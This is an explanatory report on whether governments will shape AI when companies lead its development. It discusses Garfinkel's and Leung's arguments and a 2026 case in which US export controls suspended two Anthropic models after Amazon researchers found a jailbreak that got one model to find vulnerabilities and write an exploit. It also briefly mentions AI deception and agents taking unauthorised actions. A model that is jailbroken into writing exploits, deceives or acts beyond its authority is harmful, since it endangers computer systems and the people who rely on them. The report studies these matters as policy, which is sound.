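# Why governments may matter for AI governance even if private firms lead AI research and development

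## Who builds advanced AI, and the argument that governments will still matter

AI governance consists of the rules, institutions and practices that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. Some are public, such as statutes, regulators and treaties, and others are private, such as a company's testing policy or an industry standard. Private companies train nearly all of the most capable AI models, which raises the question of whether governments will direct the technology's development or mostly react to what companies have already done.

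A state is the lasting public authority that makes and enforces law in a territory. A government is the body that runs the state at a given time. The state's courts, ministries and treaties remain when the government changes. (This report uses "US states" for states such as California and Texas.) A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains the most capable AI models of its time. A safety failure occurs when an AI system causes harm or takes an unauthorised action that its developer did not intend, such as an AI agent breaking into a computer system that nobody asked it to enter.

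Governments hold formal legal authority over AI, but large technology firms supply many of the critical resources needed to build it, as Tran (2026) points out in *Who Can Change Course?*, a review of research on national control over AI. A regulator may have strong legal powers but too few qualified staff to use them.

### How far industry leads

Academia produced more notable machine-learning models than any other sector each year until 2014, according to Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2024). In 2023, industry produced 51 such models, academia 15 and governments two.

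The lead has since grown. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 95 notable models for 2025. Companies working without academic partners produced 87 of them, or 91.6%. Companies and universities together produced five, academia alone produced one, and two are listed as "other", since this edition has no separate category for governments. OpenAI contributed to 19 models, Google to 12 and Alibaba to 11. The research organisation Epoch AI compiles the underlying list by hand, choosing models that advanced the state of the art, have historical significance or drew many citations. The list does not cover every model, and one that a government trained in secret would presumably be missing.

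The companies also share less about their models than they used to. Developers released 80 of the 95 models without their training code, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size, training data or training time of several of their largest models. A government that wants to know how such a model was built has to ask the company or compel it to answer.

The gap in funding is just as clear. According to Stanford HAI, private investors put $344.7 billion into AI companies worldwide in 2025, 127.5% more than the year before. The United States accounted for $285.9 billion of that and China for $12.4 billion. These sums cover financing rounds such as venture capital, so they leave out what the large cloud companies spend on their own data centres. Stanford HAI estimates that from 2013 to 2024, US public spending on AI contracts and grants totalled about $20.4 billion, and European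 public contracts about $3.7 billion. US private investment in 2025 alone was therefore about fourteen times US public spending over those twelve years. The comparison is rough, because the periods differ and a grant to a university laboratory buys different things from a stake in a start-up, but no plausible correction would close a gap of that size.

Industry leads AI development in China in a slightly different sense than in the United States. Companies build the models in both countries, but China's AI sector has a great deal of state capital behind it. The Chinese government invests through guidance funds, which it sets up both to earn a return and to advance its own priorities. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that these funds put $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023, more than the $131.8 billion of private AI investment it records for China from 2013 to 2025.

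### Garfinkel's answer of 2020

A short statement of the argument that governments will still matter dates from 2020, when the imbalance was already visible. It comes from *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good. In the thread, Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, took questions from readers after appearing on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation. The podcast interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), touched on political instability and lock-in as well as technical safety.

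One reader asked about careers in government AI policy and gave two reasons to be sceptical of them. First, governments would probably not become leaders in AI development. The reader argued that a state has to master nuclear technology to get nuclear weapons but can buy AI weapons from contractors. Most other competition between nations is economic, the reader added, and a government gets more growth by backing domestic AI firms than by building AI itself. Second, government careers look especially attractive if the intersection of AI and war is crucial, and the reader doubted that focusing on AI was the best way to make devastating wars less likely.

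Garfinkel replied that he felt "pretty positively" about such careers. He did not answer the point about war directly, and for the sake of argument he granted the point about development: governments might do little important AI research in-house, and private actors might go on paying for most of it. He denied that governments would therefore be marginal. His reply runs to two paragraphs, which one can set out as five premises and a conclusion:

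1. If safety failures become increasingly damaging, or if catastrophic ones become clearly plausible, national governments will not stay passive.
2. If important institutions or design decisions concerning AI become locked in, meaning very costly or impossible to change, governments will take a large part in shaping them.
3. States are the most important actors for many of the problems that arise if AI causes political instability.
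4. Private actors alone cannot supply certain remedies, namely binding safety regulation, international agreements and truly enormous research budgets.
5. AI governance work proves most useful in futures that contain catastrophic safety risks, major instability caused by AI, or opportunities to lock in key features of the world.

*Conclusion:* in most of the futures where AI governance work proves very useful, governments will really matter.

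Garfinkel judged what was "useful" from a longtermist perspective, which holds that an action's moral importance depends mostly on its effects on the far future. A reader who cares mainly about the next ten years might pick out different futures in premise 5, such as ones where automated hiring tools discriminate widely, and would need a separate argument about governments for those.

The first three premises concern what governments will do, or how central they will be, once certain problems arise. They leave open the possibility that companies could handle those problems just as well by themselves. Premise 4, which concerns remedies, rules this out, at least for problems that require law, treaties or very large sums.

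In other answers in the same thread, Garfinkel said he expected AI progress to be fairly continuous, with lesser failures appearing before great ones. He thought, for instance, that people would notice failed or limited acts of deception by AI systems before any system could deceive with catastrophic results. Premise 1 depends on an assumption like this, which the short reply leaves unstated. Governments can respond to damage only if they can see it and survive it, and a sudden jump from harmless systems to catastrophic ones would leave them little time to respond. The clause about failures becoming "clearly plausible" helps somewhat, since it allows governments to act on a warning, but legislators would first have to find the warning credible.

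He also thought that gradual progress would make political instability and what he called "bad attractor states" more important relative to safety failures. An attractor state is a condition that a society easily slides into and struggles to leave. He wrote that avoiding some of them might take international institutions far stronger than any that have existed, whereas enough researchers working hard on technical questions would solve safety problems at least in part. If he is right, his argument that governments will matter is stronger for instability and attractor states than for safety, because a frontier developer can hire safety researchers but cannot found an international institution with authority over states.

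When asked for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe within the next century, he gave a range of 0.1% to 1%, which he noted was low for people working in the field. The argument still works with such a low estimate because premise 1 requires only that catastrophic failures become plausible enough for governments to worry about them.

### Which futures the argument covers

The conclusion is conditional. Write G for "governments matter a great deal to how AI turns out" and U for "AI governance work proves very useful". Garfinkel's premises support the claim that P(G | U), the probability of G given U, is high. How likely governments are to matter overall is another quantity:

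P(G) = P(G | U) × P(U) + P(G | not U) × P(not U)

To use invented numbers, suppose there is a 30% chance of a future where governance work is very useful, and that governments matter in 90% of those futures but only 20% of the rest. Then P(G), the probability that governments matter, is 0.27 + 0.14, or 41%. Someone could therefore accept all five premises and still think that governments probably won't matter.

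This is a reasonable way to argue for the question Garfinkel was answering. A person choosing a career loses little by ignoring futures in which the career makes no difference. If companies solve every serious problem unaided, or no serious problem arises, a policy job in a ministry would be a modest waste, but so, probably, would a policy job anywhere else. The choice between them should depend on the futures where the work matters. The same reasoning would be misleading as a prediction about the world, because it excludes the futures that most favour the other side.

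This selection of futures does not make the conclusion true by definition, although parts of the argument come close. Only states can enact binding law or conclude treaties, because that is roughly what those words mean, and political instability is by nature a disturbance in the affairs of a state. If premise 5 had picked out futures in which public rules are the remedy, the conclusion would follow from that choice and there would be nothing to investigate. But Garfinkel selected futures by the problem they contain and left the remedy open. The selected set therefore includes a future with grave safety risks in which frontier developers remove the danger through their own research and shared technical standards, without legislatures acting. AI governance work, in the broad sense that includes private rules, would be very useful in that future, but governments would hardly matter, which counts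 against the conclusion.

The remaining claims are factual and vary in strength. The claim about safety failures is the easiest to test because it implies that governments will do more as AI causes, or credibly threatens, more damage. It would count against the claim if governments did nothing after serious harm, or if they only wrote the companies' existing practices into law.

The claim about lock-in is shakier. A technical design can become entrenched before any legislature takes an interest, because thousands of businesses have built on it. Garfinkel himself gave another reason for doubt in discussing the spread of farming in the Neolithic period. He noted that there is some evidence people often preferred hunting and gathering, but that communities that declined to farm lost ground to those that did, so the outcome was close to inevitable whatever any one group wanted. Competition could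 similarly leave rival governments today with formal authority over AI but, in effect, no choice about it. Garfinkel thought AI might differ if one political community became much more powerful than the others, or if values and institutions became more stable in a world largely run by AI systems.

Some possible remedies rely on tools that only states possess, but whether anyone needs those tools and whether they work are open questions. The argument that governments matter because of their enormous research budgets has weakened the most since 2020, because private investors now commit far more in one year than US public awards total in a decade. A narrower version still holds, since companies have little reason to spend on that scale on research whose benefits they cannot sell, which may include safety research that helps every developer equally.

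### The rival view

The follower view holds that governments will approve or slightly adjust what companies have already decided. On this view, because companies have more money, expertise and information than governments, they will also shape the rules, even when a crisis prompts politicians to act.

Some writers, including Jade Leung, have made a positive case for companies taking the lead, but a person can hold the follower view simply as a forecast and regret it. How legislators learn about AI gives the forecast some support. The number of witnesses at AI-related hearings in the US Congress rose from 5 in 2017 to 102 in 2025, and Stanford HAI found that industry's share of them rose from 13% to 37%, making it the largest group. Academia's share fell to 15%. But testifying does not give companies control over lawmakers, who may call executives in order to press them.

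In *Artificial Intelligence and the Governance Vacuum*, Eunji Emily Kim (2026), a researcher on technology and international security, contrasts AI with the early internet. A US defence agency set the internet's research agenda, federal agencies defined its protocols, and universities built its foundations with public money. When companies arrived in the 1990s, they built on this publicly designed base, so the state still had practical ways to influence the technology. With large language models, companies built the base themselves. Kim argues that governments therefore lose both influence over the technology and the ability to see where it is heading.

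Yet Kim does not conclude that governments must follow, and offers genetically modified crops as a counterexample. Governments in the 1990s ran no competing biotechnology programmes, but they set limits on the technology by deciding which organisms could enter the food system, how to assess the risks, and who had to demonstrate safety before release. If the example applies to AI, the fact that private firms build it is a much weaker reason for scepticism than the forum reader supposed. The comparison is imperfect, however, because a regulator can examine a modified seed, a fairly stable product, before anyone plants it, whereas frontier developers, as Kim notes, do not fully understand what their own models can do and find out by scaling them up and observing the results.

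## What it means for a government to matter

When people say that governments will matter to AI, they may mean that governments will be active, that government action will change how things turn out, or that governments ought to lead. Any of these can be true while the others are false, and each needs its own evidence.

Activity is the easiest to check because hearings, orders and statutes leave records that anyone can count. Influence is the difference between what happened after a government acted and what would have happened if it had not. Researchers cannot observe the second, so they have to estimate it. Whether governments ought to lead is a value judgement that depends on what one wants from AI and on how well anyone else would do the job.

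A legislature that orders companies to publish safety policies they already publish is active but changes little. A government can also have influence while doing almost nothing, as when a company delays a product because it expects a ministry to object. Whether governments should lead is a separate question from whether they will, so someone may believe they should lead but expect them to fail at it.

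Garfinkel argues that governments will really matter because they will not stay passive in the face of damage, but a government can respond to a disaster ineffectively. His point that only states can supply binding law and treaties narrows this gap between acting and having influence, if those laws and treaties work. None of his premises requires governments to use their power well.

### Authority, capacity and will

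To have influence, a government usually needs legal authority, state capacity and political will. Legal authority is power that the law gives to an official or agency. State capacity is a government's ability to carry out its decisions, including its expertise, staff, money and information. Political will is the willingness of people in office to use their power despite consequences such as a quarrel with an industry that investors and voters admire.

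In *AI Policy Levers*, Fischer, Leung and colleagues (2021), including Garfinkel, reviewed ten tools the US government could use under existing laws to shape AI for national security. They thought several were unlikely to see much use, for different reasons. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produces it. Many legal experts would consider a similar rule for AI research unconstitutional, so the government may lack the authority for one. If officials instead asked to read sensitive AI papers before publication, they would lack the capacity, because the research community is very large, and few researchers would volunteer. The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the president broad authority to make companies supply goods and services for national defence, but Fischer and colleagues thought the will to apply it to AI was missing,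 because they found it hard to imagine why a president would do so.

### The levers a state holds

The 2021 review covered only domestic, formal and direct tools based on existing law. Fischer and colleagues left out new statutes and wartime powers, but noted that either could give the government much stronger control. The table adds new legislation and groups the main tools by how they reach a frontier developer.

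| Lever | What a government can do with it | Likelihood of use for national security, according to Fischer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Legislation | Create new duties, penalties and agencies | Outside the review |
| Licensing | Forbid an act, such as sending technology abroad, without a permit | Export controls already in use, further use likely |
| Procurement and research funding | Attach conditions to contracts and grants, or refuse to buy | Research funding already in use, further use likely |
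| Control of inputs | Restrict foreign investment in AI firms, or visas for researchers | Investment limits already in use, further use likely; stricter visa vetting plausible |
| Emergency and secrecy powers | Compel companies to supply goods, or classify their research | Unlikely or very unlikely without a substantial rise in security concerns |
| Courts | Sue under competition law, which can lead to fines or a break-up | Unlikely where national security is the direct motive |

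A policy tool that officials use often may still be weak. Grants from the National Science Foundation, a US agency that funds basic research, give the government little influence over a project, whereas classified defence projects give it a great deal. Competition law is strong enough to break up a company, but tradition and statute make it hard to use for purposes other than competition. Some tools also damage the industry that a government wants to protect. Limits on foreign investment cut off capital, and stricter visa vetting keeps out researchers. Courts are the only one of these tools that companies and their customers can use against the government.

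Export controls have changed the most since 2021, when the Commerce Department had placed new controls on only a handful of emerging technologies. It has since restricted exports of advanced chips. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration also required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's summary, *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. (Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model.) Four months later, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

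Procurement has become a harsher tool as well. In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company and the Pentagon fell out over contract terms, as R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* recounts. An executive order of 2 June 2026 also directed agencies to build a framework for companies to voluntarily submit models for review before release, which resembles the idea of screening research papers. That scheme avoids one difficulty that Fischer and colleagues foresaw, because it deals with a few frontier developers rather than thousands of AI researchers.

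The 2021 review's ranking held up fairly well. When the US government moved against a frontier model in June 2026, it used export controls, which the review had rated likely. How it used them was less predictable, because the review had treated export controls as a means of denying technology to rival countries, and this time the people who lost access included Americans.

### The directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

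On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Anthropic made Fable 5 generally available with strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts.

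Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a "jailbreak", or a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of their findings, and officials telephoned Anthropic on Friday 12 June. FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* gives conflicting accounts of those calls. One source said the company dismissed the concerns. A source close to Anthropic said that officials gave no details at first and asked the company to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, and that it never refused to fix anything.

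At 5:21pm that day, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. According to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg story in the Straits Times based on a copy of the letter, Anthropic now needed a licence to export or transfer either model to any destination or to any "foreign person", including its own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company failed to comply. US citizens and permanent residents could in principle have kept their access, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called the licence requirement the first known US use of export controls to regulate a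 particular frontier model.

### The legal basis

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows the Commerce Department to control exports of technology that has both civilian and military uses. The department normally does this by writing general rules, but it can also send a company an "is-informed" letter, privately telling it that it needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. These letters take effect immediately, without public consultation, and the department had often sent them to chip companies about sales to China. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The department could therefore try to use export controls to restrict access by foreign users in the United States.

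Lutnick cited a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a power to require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services. But it finds no precedent for responding to that worry with a worldwide requirement that covers every foreign person.

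A more basic difficulty is that using a model over the internet may not be an export. The user sends a prompt and gets an answer, while the weights stay on the company's servers. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department said that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

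The government could reply in two ways. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, points out that the regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, so an answer that helps someone build a cyberweapon might count as technology. Officials could also argue that access amounts to release because of distillation, in which a rival asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* counters that engineers can sometimes reconstruct an ordinary program's source code from the version that a computer runs, yet the deemed-export rule doesn't cover that version.

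Rozenshtein judged the authority plausible on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter. The Harvard essay, written with the letter's text available, calls the authority novel and uncertain. The essay's judgement deserves more weight because Lutnick imposed the requirement on the models themselves and did not mention particular dangerous answers, so Rozenshtein's best argument hardly applies. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the directive. The department lifted the controls a week later.

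### The two sides' accounts

Lutnick's letter gave no reasons, but David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead AI adviser, gave some in public. According to Rozenshtein's summary, Sacks said that a trusted partner had demonstrated a jailbreak serious enough to make a cyberweapon usable, that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. A senior official told FOX Business that the company's "recklessness" had led to the controls, and several sources said the government had told Anthropic to expect this release to be the first test of the new executive order. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, mentions another possible motive. Officials reportedly feared that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, but that account rests on a single source, and Anthropic says nobody raised the matter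 with it.

Anthropic objected the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially meant asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it. The vulnerabilities it had seen were minor and already known, and other public models could find them without a jailbreak. The company argued that applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases, because no developer can yet make a model jailbreak-proof. It still said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

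Anthropic later ran its own tests, in which several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could produce the exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small older model, and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic has a stake in these results, but they are specific enough for others to check, and officials have published nothing comparable to support their view.

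### The terms of return

The government eased the controls in stages. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. According to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026), more than 100 US companies and federal agencies regained access to the model. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to general use the next day.

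By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens for dangerous requests, and reported that it blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocked more coding requests that were harmless, which Anthropic's software then passed to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Some users complained that Fable 5 was worse after its return, according to the newsletter article *Fable’s Return and Fallout*.

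The company also made four commitments to the government. It would give designated agencies early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and let them test the safeguards before broad release. It would quickly report significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse. It would assign staff and computing power to joint research, and work towards a shared, voluntary security standard for the industry.

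These commitments are voluntary, so no court or agency can enforce them as such, and Anthropic presented them as partly a continuation of existing work. But Anthropic made them eighteen days after losing its best product because of a letter, which gives it a strong reason to keep them. In *License to Model* (2026), the law firm HSF Kramer also questions how voluntary the new pre-release review can be, given that Anthropic had shown the government a preview of its model and still came under export controls.

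### What the case shows about power

The US government did none of the research behind Fable 5, yet it got the model off the market in an evening. It could do this because Anthropic is a US company whose executives could face prosecution in US courts, and because Anthropic ran the model on servers where it could cut off access at once, not because the government had superior knowledge or money. This case challenges the argument that governments must follow companies because companies build the AI.

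The same letter would have achieved much less if either condition had been missing. Nobody can recall a model whose weights thousands of people have already downloaded, and a US official cannot suspend a Chinese company's service by writing to it. Fischer and colleagues reviewed only levers over US-based actors, and the June directive worked because its target was based in the US.

The government did not need settled legal authority to get compliance, at least for the first few weeks. Anthropic disagreed with the directive but complied, and the early court challenge came from a customer. A company preparing to sell shares to the public, as Anthropic was, has good reason not to test a threat of criminal penalties in court. Legal authority matters more over a longer period, because if a judge ruled that remote access is not an export, the department would lose this power until Congress restored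 it.

A government can also have power over a company without achieving the outcome it wants. The government wanted to keep dangerous hacking abilities away from hostile users. If Anthropic's tests are right, anyone who lost Fable 5 on 12 June could have got the same help from another model that evening, so the directive changed the company's business without making computer systems safer. If officials were right that the jailbreak opened up the full abilities of Mythos 5, the directive cut off abilities that attackers could not easily get elsewhere. In either case, according to CEPA, a policy institute in Washington, the shutdown hurt cyber defenders, who had been using the models to find and repair weaknesses.

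The directive's lasting influence is harder to measure. Bove observes that the return of both models put the market roughly back where it was before the government intervened. But Fable 5 now has a stricter filter, and other developers have seen that the government can intervene. On 26 June OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it would release its next models first to a small group of partners whose participation it had shared with the government. The directive may have made OpenAI more willing to agree, but the executive order was already pushing companies in that direction, and outsiders cannot separate the two effects.

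### What it leaves open about competence

Officials needed hardly any technical capacity to stop Fable 5, but much more to know whether they should. The government had helped test the model's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, but it learned of the weakness from Amazon. Relying on outsiders does not prove incompetence, since food regulators also act on reports from hospitals. But competent officials would have been able to judge for themselves how serious Amazon's finding was, and there is little public evidence on whether they could.

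S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that no interagency review preceded the directive and that the law did not require one. According to Anthropic, researchers at the department's own AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, examined the safeguards from before and after the change and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the people who wrote the letter either did not rely on the department's specialists or had evidence that remains secret. The original wording also shut out Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom might have been needed to repair the fault, and Lutnick took two weeks to exempt them.

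The repair depended on Anthropic, whose engineers trained the new classifier. Anthropic is also drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, partly because governments have no agreed standard for when to act. The government could remove a product on its own, but it needed the industry to make a safer version, and it may use the industry's scale next time.

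Whether the government should have acted is a separate question. R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that officials applied controls selectively to a company they disliked. The libertarian Cato Institute argues that if such restrictions are lawful and necessary, the administration should have applied them to other developers' models with similar abilities. William Reinsch, who once ran US export controls, is less sure that officials had a good option. In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, he writes that controls that are too loose let adversaries obtain dangerous technology, while controls that are too tight drive buyers to foreign rivals. He doubts that technical fixes will permanently resolve the problem.

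Published criteria would at least let outsiders tell a sound decision from a vindictive one. On 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick for the department's legal authorities, technical evaluations and criteria (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls*, 2026). Kessler told Congress in July that the controls had been a step towards objective, government-wide standards (Swift, *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*, 2026). In August, senators were still asking the administration what public process and standards it used to decide when a model is too dangerous to release (Sen. Gillibrand's office, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026).

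## The view that governments will remain followers

Governments can fine, prosecute or shut down AI companies, so anyone who expects governments to remain followers has to explain why they would mostly adopt those companies' ideas about how to run the industry. Jade Leung, then a doctoral student at the University of Oxford, gave much of the explanation in a 2018 talk at Effective Altruism Global, a conference on how to do the most good. Leung wanted companies to lead, but her reasons for doubting governments are equally good reasons to expect governments to follow.

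### Leung's case for company leadership

Leung put forward three propositions:

1. States are ill-equipped to lead while a system for governing AI is still taking shape.
2. Private AI laboratories are in a better position to lead, and perhaps the best.
3. Laboratories can have self-interested reasons to lead in ways that serve the public, and to some extent they already do.

She used "governance" to mean the norms, processes and institutions that steer people towards solving a collective action problem, in which each party gains by defecting although all would be better off if all cooperated. Passing laws is only one part of that work. It also involves agreeing on common measurements and obtaining, funding and monitoring commitments, much of which companies can do without a legislature.

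Leung accepted the usual reasons for relying on states. They have legitimate political authority, only they can legislate, and they have a mandate to supply public goods, which markets undersupply because people can benefit without paying. But she thought these advantages were weakening. Many problems now extend beyond the reach of any single state's laws. Statutes are written as if a technology will not change. Officials who lack technical expertise cannot judge an uncertain technology well, so they either restrict it early out of fear or do too little too late. An AI laboratory, by contrast, sees new results as they arrive and already works in many countries.

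Her third proposition assumes only that companies want profit. Bad regulation is expensive for them, and she cited US bans on certain biotechnology products and export controls that cost firms sales. A company can try to avoid such rules by doing in advance what a sensible regulator would want. Customers and employees put pressure on companies too, and that year people had objected to some of the AI work at Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Companies also need functioning markets and stable societies, which an AI disaster could destroy.

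The first of these incentives depends on the state, because a company that expected governments always to follow would have no regulation to forestall and would lose one of its main reasons to behave well. Leung's argument is therefore strongest where governments hold back but could plausibly step in. It gives less support to the idea that companies would govern AI responsibly if governments were permanently weak.

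### Her two examples

Companies that make DNA to order began voluntarily screening orders for signs of malicious use. The US government made screening its policy a couple of years after most of these companies in the United States had adopted it. People who hold the follower view expect a very similar pattern for AI. The example also shows a weakness of voluntary schemes, because someone who wants a dangerous sequence needs to find only one company that does not screen.

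Leung's other example was cryptography, the science of keeping messages secret. IBM and a specialist security firm did much of the early research that brought strong encryption to market, and their work largely became the American standard and then spread worldwide. But Leung's doctoral thesis, *Who will govern artificial intelligence?* (2019), describes government interventions that make this look less like a case of company leadership. The National Security Agency, the US agency that intercepts foreign communications, lobbied covertly for weaker encryption standards. The government also used the Invention Secrecy Act to seize patents that mattered for security, and officials privately pressed researchers to withdraw papers.

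Leung acknowledged that companies cannot pass laws and that outside groups often need to monitor whether companies keep their promises. When a listener asked about Google and Microsoft making opposite decisions on government contracts, she said that some companies may care about ethics while others "really just don't" and can get away with it. Another listener pointed out that nobody elects AI laboratories. She replied that one might accept less democracy in exchange for faster and better-designed rules, but admitted she had no solution if a laboratory's leaders chose badly.

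A reader of the transcript objected that Leung had compared companies at their best with regulation at its worst. A legislature can set broad principles and let experts fill in the details. It can also let companies work as they like if they show they have taken suitable precautions, or make senior managers legally responsible. The reader named Britain's nuclear regulator as a good example. If regulators can work this way, much of the rigidity Leung described comes from one style of lawmaking. The objection doesn't answer her point about expertise, because officials still have to judge whether a company has shown that its precautions are suitable.

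### What three older technologies suggest

Leung's thesis is more favourable to governments than her talk. In the thesis, she studied what she called strategic general purpose technologies, which have many uses, great economic value and substantial effects on national security. She proposed that states, companies and researchers behave in fairly predictable ways as such a technology matures.

In the first phase, governments pay for most of the research because commercial prospects are too uncertain for private investors. Once products appear, companies take over the funding and become better at innovating than the state, while officials start to worry about misuse. In the last phase, a few companies dominate the market and their conflicts with the state intensify. That phase typically starts when a sudden event, such as a prominent failure or a case of misuse, frightens the public and gives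 governments the momentum to regulate.

Leung tested this pattern against the US history of aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography. The table shows how the findings most relevant to the follower view changed as each technology matured.

| As the technology matured | Aerospace | Biotechnology | Cryptography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of state research funding | Fell | Fell | Fell |
| State's power to shape the industry through law | Stayed about the same | Rose | Rose |
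| State efforts to stop companies spreading the technology | Rose | Rose | Rose |
| State's need for companies' technology | Rose | Rose | Rose |

State funding became less important in all three industries, but the state did not lose its legal power over companies in any of them. In aerospace that power stayed level because the industry grew up under existing aviation rules. These cases are evidence against the idea that a government must follow companies because it no longer pays for most of the research. The last row of the table supports the view that governments will remain followers, since a government that relies on companies for military technology has a reason not to antagonise them.

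Leung predicted from this history that AI companies would face growing legal restrictions, mainly through export controls and mainly for national security reasons. This contradicted the common belief that the companies were too powerful to regulate. The directive that took Fable 5 off the market in June 2026, seven years after her prediction, fits it well.

However, three cases from one country are thin evidence. Leung chose technologies that states already considered vital to security, and she refined her model while studying them, so it fits them partly because of how she built it. AI also began as a civilian technology, like biotechnology and unlike aerospace. Leung thought a state might be less willing to constrain an industry with civilian origins, but she could not determine this from her cases. And most of the restrictions she found protected secrets or kept technology from foreign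 rivals. A government can actively impose such restrictions while leaving companies to decide how safe their products need to be at home.

### The pacing problem

The pacing problem is that technology changes faster than governments can write and revise law. The European Union's AI Act is an example. The European Commission proposed the act in 2021, and the EU adopted it three years later. After ChatGPT came out in late 2022, legislators hurried to add rules for a kind of AI that the original draft had not dealt with. Simon Chesterman, a law professor at the National University of Singapore, describes these events in *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review essay on the global governance of AI.

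Moving sooner would not have solved the problem, because of the dilemma David Collingridge described in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. A new technology is easy to control, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify controlling it. By the time the harms are plain, people and businesses rely on the technology, and control has become slow and expensive. Chesterman gives recent examples of regulating too early and too late. The United States fell behind in stem-cell research after religious lobbyists won a moratorium in 2001, and governments left social media alone for two decades before struggling to deal with its harms. Early laws can also reach too far. Read literally, the US computer-crime statute of 1984 threatened people with jail for sharing a password with a spouse.

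These examples show governments legislating badly, but only the social media case shows them following. In the stem-cell case, politicians may have been unwise to stop research that scientists wanted to do, but they were not deferring to the scientists.

Collingridge advised worrying less about forecasting harms and more about keeping decisions flexible or reversible. In *Radical Optionality*, Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock offer a version of this advice for AI, arguing that governments should prepare to regulate before they know what the rules should say. They propose that governments protect employees who disclose dangers, develop the ability to test models before release, let regulators update legal definitions without a new statute, and require companies to report on their most capable models. They assume that good institutions take a long time to build, so a government that waits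 until the risks are unmistakable will probably act too late.

The proposal answers the pacing problem in principle, since detailed rules go out of date fastest and a skilled agency with flexible powers can replace them. Winter and Bullock say the measures would put only a negligible burden on companies and would mostly cost taxpayers' money. That seems optimistic for mandatory testing, which could delay a release. The proposal is also politically difficult, because legislators would have to spend money and give an agency discretion before voters had seen a disaster that justified it. The follower view expects legislators to do nothing at that stage.

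Legislatures tend to be slower than governments as a whole. The Commerce Department stopped a frontier model in one evening with one letter. Companies also face more of the pacing problem than Leung suggested. Developers often learn what a model can do only after training it, and their knowledge becomes outdated too. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, note that an accurate assessment of an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing the models and the software around them. Still, companies lag less than governments, and that advantage may be enough to let them set the terms.

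### The expertise gap

Leung said in 2018 that governments were "not the most technology-literate institutions". Her career has since weakened the point. She left OpenAI in October 2023 for what is now the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and became its chief technology officer. According to *Jade Leung (engineer)*, an encyclopedia entry, she leads its evaluations work, which develops tests for dangerous capabilities and for the security features of frontier models. In 2025 she also became the prime minister's AI adviser.

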